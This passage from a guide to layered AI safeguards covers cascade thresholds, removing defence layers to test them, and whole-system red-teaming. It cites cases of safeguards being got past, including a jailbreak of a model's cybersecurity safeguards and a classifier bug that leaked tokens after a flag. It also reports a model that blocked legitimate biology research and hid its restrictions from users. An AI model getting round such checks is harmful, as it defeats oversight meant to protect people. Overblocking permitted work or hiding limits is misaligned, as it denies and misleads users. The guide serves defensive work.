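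The right threshold depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose the screening service loosens its first detector so that it catches 99% of attacks and flags 10% of normal pictures. If errors are independent, the cascade now catches 94% of attacks instead of 90%, but false alarms rise from 100 to 1,000 a day. The change adds about $450 a day in review costs and prevents about 3.4 more successful attacks. It is worth making only if each successful attack does more than about $130 of harm, even before counting the cost of running the second detector more often. The service estimates the harm at $20.

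### Removing layers

To find out whether a layer is worth keeping, the team can remove it and attack the system again. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a filter that checks a model's output for leaks. None of 5,000 attacks caused a leak when all the layers were active, but 23 caused minor leaks when the filter was removed.

The output filter alone also prevented every leak in its own tests. The other layers therefore made no measurable difference while the filter worked, but they limited the damage when it was missing. Whether to keep them depends on their drawbacks and on how likely the filter is to fail. Zero leaks in 5,000 attacks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 0.06%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those tested.

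The attacker should adapt again after each layer is removed. Reusing attacks designed for the full system can make the missing layer look unnecessary, because those attacks were already built to get past it.

### Testing the whole system as one target

Combining components can create faults that none of them has alone. During the human test of Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

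*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment with four defences for an AI agent's memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one defence lost access to the stored data and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, but a fault that didn't cause a crash might have passed as a valid result.

For the screening service, a test of the full system could proceed as follows:

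1. Copy the complete service, including file conversion, resizing, thresholds and the rules for sending pictures to moderators.
2. Run ordinary uploads through it and measure the total false-alarm rate, delay and cost.
3. Attack the copy with a search that must get past every layer at once, then repeat the attack using only the normal upload page.
4. For every success, record which layers raised an alarm and what the service did about it.
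5. Switch off each layer in turn, let the attack adapt and compare the results.
6. Give outside testers access, and repeat the test whenever a component changes.

Step 4 separates detection failures from response failures. If a detector flags a picture but the moderators' queue is so long that the service publishes it anyway, a better detector won't help.

Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators could not fully test Claude Fable 5 after its release, because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered. A team should give its testers a record of which component handled each request, even if ordinary users don't see it.

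### Planning for failure and recovery

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after a report that researchers at Amazon had got past its cybersecurity safeguards, the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could also do everything the technique revealed, and says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't predict how the classifier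 will perform against other techniques.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Such a scale lets a company decide in advance which reports justify an immediate shutdown. Anthropic also announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

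A recovery plan should include a way to relax emergency measures. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which Anthropic knew would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though some professional research remained blocked. Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their results. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for hiding Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced language models and made them visible.

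The screening service can prepare on a smaller scale. It should keep the previous version of each component ready to restore, name someone with authority to switch versions, and decide what happens to uploads if a detector stops working. Holding pictures during a ten-minute outage would delay about 7,000 uploads. Publishing them unchecked would normally let through less than one attack, but an attacker who noticed the outage could send many more.

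After fixing a failure, the team should also look for pictures that got through before the fix by running the repaired detectors on the last 30 days of accepted uploads, about 30 million pictures. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, moderators would review about 3,000 harmless pictures, at a cost of $1,500.
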